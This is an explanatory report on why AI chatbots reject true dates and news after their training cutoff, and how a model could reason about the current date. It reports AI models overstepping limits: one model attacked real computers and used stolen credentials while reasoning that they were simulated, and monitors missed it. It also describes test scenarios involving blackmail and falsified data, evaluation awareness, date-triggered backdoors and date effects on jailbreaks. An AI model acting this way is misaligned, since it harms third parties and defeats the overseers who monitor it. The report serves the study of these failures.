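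Less is known about Perplexity. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that such a flag leads the system to use fewer resources on a question, so the answer could rest on old data. This doesn't establish whether Perplexity searched, since the phrase "as of late 2025" would fit both search results that were a few weeks old and a recently trained model that ran no search.

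Marcus attributes the errors to the technology itself, since a language model on its own has no information from after its training. That explains why ChatGPT needed to search, but not why Claude and Google's chatbot, which also run on models with fixed weights, got the answer right. The lack of search explains why ChatGPT had no information about the raid, but a model that allowed for fifteen months of unknown events would have answered that it had none.

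The denials may also have lasted longer than a few hours. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation in which the blogger tried to correct ChatGPT about Maduro's capture. The conversation could be older than the post, so it is only weak evidence that the problem persisted.

CJR's main concern is the effect on readers. Someone who has heard a true report and then reads that it "likely" comes from misinformation may conclude that the news source was lying. Like a stale answer, a denial leaves the user with an old fact, but it can also make the user distrust the source that was right.

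### Stating the right year and getting the next one wrong

In January 2026 several systems answered "no" when asked whether 2027 was next year. Futurism found that Google's AI Overview correctly gave the current year as 2026 but said that 2027 was two years away, and that next year was 2028, with 2027 coming the year after. Posts on Reddit showed that it had been giving the wrong answer for well over a week.

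ChatGPT, running the free version of GPT-5.2, also answered no at first, then corrected itself, explaining that 2027 was next year because the current year was 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered no, then gave the date as Thursday, 15 January 2026, and concluded that next year would be 2027. It then withdrew its "no" because it contradicted this conclusion. Gemini 3 answered correctly when Futurism asked it the question.

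Supplying the date again would not have helped, because the systems already had it. The word order suggests that the two chatbots went wrong because a model writes from left to right, and both answered "no" before they wrote out the year and did the sum. A reasoning trace, or an instruction to work out the answer before stating it, would let the model do the sum first.

The "no" itself may come from the training data. These models had learned from text written before 2026, and in 2025 "2027 is two years away" was true. The AI Overview's answer looks like that sentence with a new year inserted. This is a guess, and Gemini 3's correct answer shows that old text doesn't make the mistake inevitable.

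A model can write down the current date first and still treat earlier dates as the future. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025), another post on Google's forum, a user shares the model's comments on a long document. The model gave the current date as 3 April 2025. It then objected that the document described events from January to March 2025 as past, including the January fires in Southern California, and that some footnotes cited web pages accessed on 1 April. It suggested that the author was writing from the future, perhaps as a scenario, and recommended rewriting these events as possibilities or projections to fit the current date.

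Following this advice would have made a correct document incorrect. The model had the date and used it in its argument, yet it treated a day two days before it as the future. Something similar could happen if the year a model states differs from the year at which its verbs change tense, as it does in the OLMo2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied. Nobody has tested whether the two years differ in Gemini.

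On the same day, Gemini 2.5 told one user that it could not be 3 April 2025, and told another that it was 3 April 2025 but that March was still to come. Putting the date in the system prompt might have helped the first user. The second user needed a model that compared each date in the document with the current date, either by reasoning or by running a short program.

### Whether newer models still reject the date

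Date disbelief has probably become rarer in chatbots that can search, but the evidence is poor. The best-known cases are from April 2025 to January 2026. No comparable case is known for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 models, all released in or after September 2026.

Even in January 2026, some products reported Maduro's capture correctly, including two in Barrett's test. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions about it and found most of them accurate. That article is dated 5 January, the same day the Tow Center got a correct answer from ChatGPT. These later tests were easier than Barrett's because two more days of news coverage were available by then.

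Later comparisons mostly measure faults other than rejecting the date. For *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war*, Tom's Guide gave the three chatbots seven prompts about the March 2026 strikes on Iran and said in its headline that one of them supplied fake news. Inventing events is a serious fault, but a chatbot that does so may still accept true ones. The September comparison found a stale answer, but a model that gives stale answers may drop them as soon as someone corrects it.

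Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reports November benchmark results in which Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the newest models, was the least likely to hallucinate, or state false things with confidence. This would be a large change for Google. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a correct answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time rather than declining or holding back. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was 26%.

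Fewer hallucinations should mean fewer invented explanations like those ChatGPT gave for the "confusion" about Maduro, but they don't guarantee that a model will believe a true date. A model that has learned to be careful about unsupported claims could even become more likely to dismiss news it can't confirm. The older results also show no simple link between hallucination rates and how models handle dates. Gemini 3, which had a high hallucination rate, passed the "next year" question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was 48%, had trouble with it.

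Better training is only one possible reason for the absence of new complaints. Products may now search more readily, which hides the problem from anyone who leaves search on. People may also be less likely to report a chatbot that gets the year wrong, because it is less of a novelty than it was in 2025. None of the known cases includes a count of the conversations in which the same model accepted the date, so there is no way to tell how common the failure was in Gemini 3 or how much rarer it has become.

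A fair comparison of old and new models would turn search off, give each model true dates and news from the same number of months after its cutoff, and count the rejections. It would also need to include dates in a later calendar year than the cutoff. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both have cutoffs in 2026, so a model that took the last year in its data as the present would be right about the year until 31 December 2026 and wrong from January 2027.

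## Real news taken for fiction or a test

Gemini 3 told Andrej Karpathy openly that his evidence was fake. A model can also disbelieve the current date in its reasoning and still answer correctly, in which case the user can see the disbelief only by opening the reasoning trace. The fullest record of this hidden form of date disbelief is *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a 12 February blog post by someone who uses several AI models at work. The blogger thought that Gemini 3 Pro could be much smarter than its rivals but that strange errors often held it back. The most common error was treating everything since its training as a giant hypothetical.

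### From an unfamiliar date to a test

The blogger first asked who leads the Department of War, the name the Trump administration had given the Department of Defense five months earlier. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning it put the word "news" in quotation marks and called the search results suspicious. The results had dates in 2026 and referred to a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president, which the model took as signs of "alternate reality or satire". One result came from SpaceForce.mil, and only the US military can use a .mil address.

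When Gemini was asked which language models were at the frontier, it found search results about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, which people were already using. It classified the models as "future" and the results as "fictional projections". It then started to analyse how such projections might affect people's expectations of AI.

When asked about the vice-president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, the model concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and described a scenario in which Trump had won, Vance was vice-president and Kirk had been assassinated in 2025. It inferred that someone was testing how it handled such scenarios, and took the prompt's date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of this. It planned to answer as if the material were true and to add a disclaimer only if necessary.

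The blogger also asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. Gemini inferred from the year that the user wanted predictions or had set the question in a fictional world. It considered other explanations, including a special testing mode and a wrong system clock, and decided to write a "future forecast" in the form of current news.

In each case the model meets a name or date it doesn't expect and attributes the mismatch to the source rather than to its own estimate of the date. Each further unfamiliar detail then makes the source seem less reliable. Vance's office, Kirk's death and GPT-5.2 seem like separate oddities, although the passage of a year would explain all three. So many consistent oddities suggest that somebody invented them, for satire, a simulation or a test. Once the model treats the prompt as a possible test, the date in it can't correct the mistake, because a tester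 could have written the date too.

A model that thinks it is in a test scenario set in 2026 can still answer correctly if it plays along. It will report what the search results contain, as would a model that believes it is 2026.

Some of the events Gemini doubted happened before its official cutoff. Its training data ends in January 2025, two months after Trump and Vance won the election, yet it treated their victory as counterfactual. This fits a model whose default year is 2024 and whose training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff.

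One person chose these excerpts from four conversations, and they read like the summaries that Google shows users in place of the full reasoning, so some of the wording may come from the summarizer. But the pattern is older than Gemini 3. In *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user told Gemini 2.5 that it was 29 March 2025, and the model replied as though the user were describing a hypothetical future. The user then sent a screenshot of a phone showing the date, and the model called that "hypothetical" too.

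### What the suspicion costs

In the traces, Gemini wasted some of its reasoning on whether the Department of War was satire when it already had the answer. Longer reasoning takes more time and computing power, and developers who use a model through its API usually pay for the reasoning text too. Nobody has published a count of how much of Gemini's reasoning was wasted this way.

A model that mistakes real news for fiction or a test is likely to add needless disclaimers, but the evidence here is only indirect. Gemini considered adding one to its answer about Vance, but the blogger doesn't report that it did. A disclaimer that treated real news as a hypothetical scenario could mislead a reader as an outright denial would, though less strongly.

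A more serious problem arises when the model acts to suit the setting it has imagined. A "future forecast" written as news could mix past events with ones that had only been scheduled. The blogger found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so this is mostly an inference from its reasoning. There is one user report of visible harm, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*. The user was converting a website to another format with Google's coding tool when the model offered to add references about a war. Every link it supplied was dead, and the model explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. When the user asked the ordinary Gemini website instead, it gave several good links. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, and models invented links long before anyone complained about dates, though a model that believes it is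 writing about the future might well invent its sources.

In the best-documented case of a model acting on a false belief about its setting, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers after citing the year 2026 as proof that they were simulated. Whether that belief caused the attack is disputed, but the case is directly relevant to whether it is useful for a model to suspect a test.

### A partial repair

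Google may have reduced the problem in late 2025. A forum user who had told several Google DeepMind employees about Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour later retried some of the questions that had reliably made the model suspicious about the year, and reported that they no longer did. The user guessed that Google had changed the prompt or trained the model further.

Another user replied with an excerpt from the same day. The system prompt gave the date as December 2025, and the model allowed that the user's story could be plausible if that date was right. It then doubted the story for mentioning GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that it said did not exist "as of early 2025". Both existed by December. The model had provisionally accepted the date but was still judging the facts as of its training cutoff. The first user concluded from this excerpt that the fix was superficial and partial.

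Both accounts are anecdotes, and Google does not appear to have said publicly whether it changed anything. A new line in the system prompt would fit both accounts, since it could give the model the date without changing how the model treats unfamiliar names. Further training that covered only some kinds of question would also fit.

Any change Google made did not remove the behaviour, which still appears in the traces about the Department of War from two months later. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind measured date confusion with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, and found it in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The users had discussed a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the result can't show how well a repair to that model worked. One commenter on the February post thought the behaviour would be easy to train away.

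### Can a date separate training from use?

Gemini took a late date as a sign of a test. In principle, a model could also learn the opposite, that a late date means real use. True dates in the training examples are no later than the training run, and users always arrive afterwards, so a model could use the date to tell training from real use. It might then behave well in training and differently with users. Developers would find this hard to detect if they tested the model only on prompts with old dates.

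The argument holds only if training and use have different dates, the model responds to those dates, and the model treats the difference as a reason to act differently.

The dates do differ, but they separate training from everything after it, including most tests. In many open models, the chat template, the code that formats a conversation for the model, automatically writes the current date into the prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined eleven widely used sets of testing software and found that none holds this date fixed by default. A model tested in August and used by a customer in September is then shown the current date each time. Both dates are past the cutoff, and the model can't tell from the date alone which is the test.

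Scripted scenarios are an exception, because their writers choose the date. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model was given the date 22 November 2024, about a year before the report came out. A date that old is a fair clue that a setting is artificial, but Gemini's reasoning about 2026 treated the latest dates as suspicious instead.

Changing the date in a prompt also changes models' answers, though mostly not in a consistent direction. Zahran and colleagues gave six open models the same questions in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, varying only the date in the prompt. They removed the randomness from the models' answers, so any difference had to come from the date. Between pairs of dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. These switches largely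 cancelled out, so the overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, about the same as changing the number of prompts the computer processed at once.

The date seems to act like any other small change to the prompt. If these models had learned to work differently after a certain date, we would expect their scores to shift consistently, and they didn't. Even 1 January 1970, which a broken clock can give, had about the same effect as a random recent date. Still, the models were fairly small, and the questions had little to do with whether a model behaves well. Changing the date also stopped between 15% and 32% of the successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) that the team had reproduced on one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B. So a date can alter a model's safety behaviour, but this doesn't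 show that the model took the date to mean nobody was watching.

There is better evidence that models notice artificial settings. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. Google's staff read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in safety tests and found several clear examples. In one test, set in November 2024, the model sent an email and saw that its timestamp was two hours later than expected. The model wrote that this "might be a simulation artifact" and carried on. The setting was in fact artificial. Google also found at least one case in the model's training where it suspected that a long conversation was a memory test. In situations that seemed impossible or contradictory, it sometimes became emotional, and in one it wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

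These examples suggest a possible reason why Gemini treats real news as fake. Its training includes many invented settings, some with inconsistent dates, and if it learns to treat those as fake, it may do the same with a real search result from 2026. But this is a guess, and Google does not connect the two behaviours.

None of this shows a model using a late date to conclude that it is in real use and can behave less carefully. Ordinary training can't directly reward that inference, because it contains few or no examples from the later period in which the behaviour would appear. The model would have to reach it by generalising or by reasoning about its situation. Researchers have deliberately trained models to change their behaviour when a certain date appears, which shows that such a change is possible but not that a model would learn it by accident. A stricter test would give a model the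 same ethical choices with dates before and after its cutoff and compare what it does.

### Does suspicion of a test keep a model well behaved?

Some people have suggested, half in jest, that Gemini's confusion could be useful. If the world stays strange enough, a model will keep mistaking the events of 2026 for a test and will keep behaving well. The same idea appears in a story about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, but which spares humanity because it can never be sure that its creators aren't watching.

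The interpretability team at Google DeepMind cites some evidence for this from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus. The model misbehaved less often when its reasoning mentioned being tested, and more often when researchers altered its internal activations to make such thoughts rarer. The intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, although altering activations can have side effects.

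Gemini did not follow the same pattern in the DeepMind team's own experiments. The team put it in three kinds of scenario that tempt a model to cheat or do harm:

- In a set of 40 workplace tasks, ethical rules conflict with a target. In one task, a clinic's patient records must be complete before an audit, but some of the data is missing.
- In a guessing game, 30% of the hints are false, but the model can open the file that contains the answer.
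- In an office drama, an AI is about to be wiped and could prevent this by blackmailing an executive over an affair.

Another language model read Gemini's full reasoning and picked out the runs in which it clearly considered the scenario artificial. Gemini acted unethically in those runs almost as often as it did overall. Its behaviour varied with the purpose it saw in the scenario. It avoided unethical acts when it suspected a trap, committed fewer when it suspected a safety test, and committed more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. In one run it recognised "a classic AI ethics test" but falsified the data anyway, and wrote with delight about what it called a clever puzzle.

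The team says that this is an association and that it has no direct evidence of cause. Scenarios that look like puzzles may also be the easiest ones to cheat in, whatever the model believes. The simulation category was among the smaller ones, and dates did not prompt the suspicions. Still, the finding weakens the case for keeping a model suspicious. In its traces about 2026, Gemini shifted between satire, a forecasting exercise, a simulation and a test as explanations, and in the experiments, suspecting a simulation was associated with worse conduct.

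Suspicion also makes tests harder to interpret. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't. Constant suspicion might avoid this problem, because the model would suspect every real conversation too and so behave the same way everywhere, but Gemini's suspicion comes and goes with the question. If the suspicion rests on a mistake about the date, it would also disappear once the developer corrected the mistake, and so would the good behaviour that depended on it.

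Developers can't simply correct for the effect. The DeepMind team points out that if suspicion can make behaviour worse as well as better, the true rate of misbehaviour in real use could be higher or lower than the rate measured in a test. The measured rate is a minimum when suspicion always improves behaviour. Looking for suspicion in the model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always verbalise it.

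The other objection to constant suspicion is that a model may take less care if it thinks its actions aren't real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems to find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials stolen this way to enter a security company's infrastructure.

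Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates and because the systems' calendars showed 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. The model never reconsidered, and when automated scanners installed its package, it took them for part of the exercise.

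Anthropic at first accepted that the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, but withdrew that explanation after a more thorough assessment. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

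So the date may have been more of an excuse than a cause. The prompt had already said that the setting was simulated, and the model might have found another reason if the date had been earlier. Recognising that a target is real also doesn't guarantee restraint. In a similar exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued its attack because it assumed the company was part of the task. Still, an excuse can matter. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and the two newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated.

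A model's reasoning that its situation is simulated can also cause monitoring systems to miss real harm. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but missed the one with Mythos 5 because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated and no real harm was being done.

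## What a model should believe about today's date

Gemini was wrong to be suspicious of the year 2026 because it had good reason to expect such a date. Developers know roughly how long after its cutoff a model will be released, and how long people will use it after that. These two periods give a fair estimate of the date when the context contains none. They also affect how much evidence a model should need before it accepts a date from someone else.

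### When the context gives no date

Suppose a developer releases a model five months after its training cutoff, and people use it evenly over the following twelve months. Customers then use it between five and seventeen months after the cutoff, and the average request comes at the midpoint, eleven months after. For a wait of *w* months and a service life of *s* months,

expected deployment gap = *w* + *s*/2.

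Customers can't use the model for the first five months after its training cutoff, so if it assumes today is its cutoff date, it will be wrong for every customer.

Five months between cutoff and release is about right for many models of 2026. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* lists Claude Fable 5 with a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, a gap of just over four months. The gap for Gemini 3.5 Flash was about sixteen months. The assumption of twelve months' use is less reliable. In June 2026, Anthropic's help page about training data still listed Claude Opus 3, whose data ends in August 2023, almost three years earlier. Use may also decline as customers move to newer models. If it falls steadily to zero over the twelve months, the average request comes only four months after release.

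| Assumptions | Earliest use (months after cutoff) | Average | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-month wait, 12 months of even use | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| 5-month wait, use falling to zero over 12 months | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 5-month wait, 24 months of even use | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| 16-month wait, 12 months of even use | 16 | 22 | 28 |

These figures start from the true cutoff, but models tend to place their cutoff too early, partly because their training data contains little about the months just before it. In LLMLagBench, the median model's estimate was about nine months early. If a model with that error adds eleven months, its answer is two months after its real cutoff and three months before its release. It should therefore move its cutoff estimate to a later date before adding any months. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the model its cutoff in fine-tuning or in the prompt.

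Users mostly want to know the year. With a five-month wait and twelve months of even use, the chance of each year depends on the month of the cutoff:

| Cutoff at the end of | Cutoff year | Next year | Year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| April | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| July | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| October | 0% | 75% | 25% |

If a model's training cutoff is at the end of January, the current year has an even chance of being the cutoff year. If the cutoff is at the end of any later month, the next year is the better guess.

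Suppose a model has a cutoff at the end of April 2026, and there is a 75% chance that the current year is 2027 and a 25% chance that it is 2026. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For the event "it is 2027", a model that is certain it's 2026 has an expected score of 0.75, and one that is certain it's 2027 has an expected score of 0.25. A refusal gives no probability, but if we read it as an even split between the two years, it also scores 0.25. "Probably 2027, but I can't be sure", read as 75%, has an expected score of about 0.19.

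The hedged answer is also more useful, because it gives people a year they can use while making clear that it may need correcting. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model cited an "internal system clock" as the source of its year, which made a guess look like a measurement.

A model should also adjust its estimate of the date during the conversation. If a user mentions version 9 of a program and the newest version the model has learned about is version 6, more time has probably passed since its cutoff than usual. Gemini 3 Pro instead treated such unfamiliar names as evidence against the source.

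### When someone gives the date

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence. Let *L* be the claim that a later date is true, *H* the claim that the later date is a hoax, and *E* the evidence, such as a news article with a recent dateline. Then

P(L | E) = P(E | L) × P(L) / [P(E | L) × P(L) + P(E | H) × P(H)].

P(L) is the prior, the probability the model gave to the later date before it saw the evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the evidence is 90% likely if the later date is true and 1% likely if it is a hoax. A model with a prior of 1% ends at

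0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0189 ≈ 48%.

A model with a prior of 99% ends at

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.891 / 0.8911 ≈ 99.99%.

Both models saw the same article and thought a hoax equally unlikely to produce it. They differ only in their priors, so a low prior can explain date disbelief without any special distrust of users. Distrust does little harm when the prior is sound. If a model thinks a hoax has a 50% chance of producing the article, instead of 1%, a prior of 99% still gives a posterior of 99.4%, but a prior of 1% gives about 2%.

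A model should start with a high prior that today's date is months past its cutoff, because nearly all use of a model happens then. Gemini 3 had no news of 2025 when it rejected Andrej Karpathy's evidence that the year was 2025, but the lack of news didn't make that date unlikely.

The same arithmetic may explain why more evidence from Karpathy didn't help. For the model with the 1% prior, two independent articles of the strength assumed above would raise its estimate to about 99%. But someone who has faked one article can fake another, so once a model suspects a hoax, further articles from the same person add little. Its estimate can stay near 48% through a long argument, until it gets evidence from another source, such as its own search.

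A model at 48% should answer that it can't tell, but Gemini 3 called the evidence fake. Either Gemini 3's prior was far below 1% or its answer didn't follow from a calculation like this one. Bayes' rule is a standard for judging a model's answers, and nobody has shown that models use it to produce them.

### Accepting a date without accepting every claim

A model can accept that it is November 2027 without accepting other claims about what has happened since its cutoff. Suppose a user gives that date and adds that a certain minister has resigned. Models are ordinarily used well after their cutoff, which is a reason to believe the date. To judge whether the minister resigned, the model has to consider how often ministers resign and where the report comes from.

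If the model's data ends in January 2026, it will have no record of a resignation in 2027 whether or not one took place, so the missing record isn't evidence either way. A gap in memory counts against a claim only if the event would have happened before the cutoff, and even then it is weak evidence if the event would have fallen in the last few months of the data. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes a reminder to Claude Opus 4.7 that it often "can't know either way" about later events, which is a sensible default when a claim has no support beyond the user's word.

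The low prior probability of a very specific event is not reason enough to doubt a report of it. People rightly believe a newspaper that prints the winning lottery number, even though that number was very unlikely to win, because a misprint was just as unlikely to produce it. Similarly, few people would invent a raid on Caracas in which US forces capture the president. The model should estimate how often such reports from users are true.

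A model that accepts the date should also be less sure of what it has learned, though some facts go out of date faster than others. If an office changes hands every four years on average, and a change is equally likely in any month, there is about a one in five chance that someone new holds it eleven months after the cutoff. A phone that its maker replaces every autumn is probably no longer the latest, while a country's capital has almost certainly stayed the same. Medicine needs particular care because, as Ai2 points out, users in such fields often treat the stated cutoff as a safeguard, although a model's knowledge of a subject may be much older.

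### Some hard cases

Elections follow a known schedule and produce a winner. If a user says that a leading candidate won an election that was due after the cutoff, the model can accept this for ordinary purposes and mention that it is relying on the user. It can still confuse the news with an older story. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, explains that an earlier system prompt for Claude had to state that Donald Trump was president. Claude would otherwise deny it, because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Claude should have used the date to distinguish the two claims, since the false claim about 2020 has no bearing on who won in 2024. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

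When an event is surprising, the quality of the source matters more than how surprising the event is. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains a notice about a suspension, connected with export controls, that happened after the model's cutoff. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the event matter-of-factly and look for newer information when it can search. The same approach would suit other surprising events with good sources. If the user is the only source and the model can't search, "can't know either way" is again the right answer.

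Other claims are as improbable in 2027 as they were in 2025. If a user writes that water has boiled at 60 °C at sea level since last spring, the model can reject this and still accept that the year is 2027. Permanent facts can be difficult to tell from those that have merely lasted a long time. Names, borders and laws can change suddenly, even after decades. The name "Department of Defense" had been in use for more than seventy years when the Trump administration introduced "Department of War".

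A model told that the year is 2150 should doubt it, because that is far beyond any ordinary service life. Suppose that one request in a million really came from 2150, and that one in ten thousand gave that year because of a typing error, a story, a broken clock or a test. The false dates would outnumber the true ones by a hundred to one. The model can use 2150 in a story or a calculation, but it should mention its doubts if someone will rely on the answer. Models often accept such dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 target years and found that a system prompt could set the year a model states in up to 94.6% of cases. But a model shouldn't treat 2150 as impossible, because anyone who keeps a copy of its weights could run it then. It should accept the year if several sources outside the user's control agree on it.

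Talkie shows why a fixed limit on the gap between a model's cutoff and today's date would be a mistake. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained only on English text from before 1931, apart from some later material that slipped through. They released it in April 2026, more than 95 years after its cutoff. A rule that limited the gap to ten years would make Talkie reject a user's correct statement that it is 2026.

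Talkie's training text gives it little reason to expect such a date, because nobody before 1931 wrote about releasing language models. It could still infer that the present is much later than 1930, since no machine of that time could hold a conversation. The developers could also have included the year in its fine-tuning examples.

Levine and colleagues measured how well Talkie predicts events after its cutoff, though they don't report telling it that the year is 2026. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how surprising each one was to the model, in bits per byte. Surprise rose after the cutoff, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. All of these events happened, so a model that treated surprise as a sign of forgery would reject many accurate descriptions of later twentieth-century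 events.

When someone asks Talkie about 2026, it offers a forecast. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie described a Europe of a billion people and steamships that travel between London and New York in ten days. It called a second world war unlikely but named possible flashpoints, including one between China and Japan. This answer would have been reasonable in 1930, but a warning that the model's knowledge is almost a century old would be more useful to someone in 2026.

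Talkie can also be too ready to accept an unfamiliar idea. Willison (2026) asked it for an SVG (a type of computer image) of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that such an image "was generated in 1860" and made up a history for it. Talkie should have answered that it didn't know what an SVG was.

Even a direct test on Talkie wouldn't show how a model with purely old knowledge responds when told that it is 2026. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations from later text in its training data. Its fine-tuning also used Claude models, one to judge its answers and another to converse with it.

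### Does accepting dates make a model easy to deceive?

A model that readily accepts dates will sometimes accept false ones, including some that people supply on purpose. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite research in which an attacker changes the stated year to trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into the model. Doubting the date is a poor defence, because the text alone may trigger the behaviour even if the model doesn't believe it.

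Most other deceptions need more than a date. Someone might write that it is 2030 and that the developer has since lifted a safety rule. A model that judges these claims separately can accept the year and still refuse the request, because a rule doesn't lapse just because time has passed. A false date alone helps a deceiver only when permission depends on the date, as with an age limit or a news embargo. In those cases the model should get the date from a source the user can't edit.

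An attacker can also exploit a model's suspicion of true dates. If the model takes them as signs of a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did, an attacker could encourage it to think that nothing it does is real.

One Gemini user has guessed that the model's suspicion is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. These attacks often work by giving the model a strange account of its situation, so a developer might train it to distrust such accounts. True news from after the cutoff could look like one.

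The guess is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied which model's responses it learned from. When they swapped the responses to 210 prompts that at least one of two source models had refused, date confusion changed no more than they would have expected from a swap of that size. Swapping the responses to prompts where at least one model had mentioned a date had a much larger effect. If a general habit of caution caused the suspicion, the refusals might have mattered more.

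But refusing a harmful request is different from resisting hidden instructions, so the experiment doesn't test the guess directly. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pre-training and SFT together. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, seem to contribute less. This counts against the guess if Google trains against prompt injection in those later stages. But an earlier Gemini model could have learned the suspicion in those stages and passed it on through responses that Google used to train later models.

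Even if the guess is right, developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a web page and still accept the page's publication date, so they don't have to choose between security and a sound sense of time.

### When a wrong date does harm

A wrong date causes harm when a model uses it to work something out, though many requests, such as translating a letter or explaining photosynthesis, don't depend on the date. Someone born on 15 March 2009 is 17 for most of 2026 and 18 for most of 2027, so a model with the wrong year could let a child past an age limit or keep an adult out. If the model assumes it is January, it may tell a user in July that a June deadline is still months away. It may also treat an expired security certificate as valid and look elsewhere for the fault.

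Checking the date is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose a model is 75% sure of the year, and a wrong year would make the user miss a payment and owe a $200 penalty. The expected loss is $50, while reading the computer's clock takes almost no effort. For a birthday poem, the expected loss is close to zero, so even a short search would waste the user's time.

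Reading a clock is usually the easiest way to check the date, but the clock can be wrong, so before deleting old records or making a large payment, a model could compare it with the date on a newly published web page. Without tools, the model can ask the user or give an answer that holds on any date, such as "this certificate expires on 30 June 2026, so renew it if that day has passed". When a model writes a program that needs the current date, the program should read the clock each time it runs. A year written into the code will be wrong the following January, even if the model guessed it correctly.

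## Changing the current year by prompt, fine-tuning and weight edits

The easiest way to change the year a model treats as current is to write the date into its prompt. Google recommends this to developers who build on Gemini, and Anthropic does it in its Claude apps. Fine-tuning and direct edits to a model's weights can also change the year. But in the small models that researchers have studied most closely, a method that changes the year in a model's answers usually doesn't change its verb tenses.

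### Dates and cutoffs in developers' prompts

Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies* gives two clauses about dates to add to the system prompt for Gemini 3 Flash. The first tells the model to follow the supplied date and time when it writes search queries, and ends, "Remember it is 2026 this year." The second reads, "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025."

The first clause refers to the "provided current time", so the developer must already supply the date elsewhere. Google says the clause helps the model "pay attention to the current day being in 2026". Evidently a date in the prompt was not always enough. Repeating the date for search queries makes sense, because a model that assumes the year is 2024 may add "2024" to its query and get old pages that seem to confirm the mistake.

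But the clause covers only the query and gives no guidance on how to interpret results from 2026. Gemini 3 Pro has found correct results and then taken them for satire or a simulation. The clause also contains a fixed year, so any developer who pasted it into a product has to edit it by January 2027. Otherwise, it will contradict the correct date that the software inserts into the prompt.

With the cutoff clause, the model doesn't have to estimate its own cutoff, which models tend to place too early. In November 2026, a model given both the current date and its cutoff can work out that more than 20 months have passed since its data ended. Google leaves the model to do that subtraction and conclude that it has probably missed a good deal.

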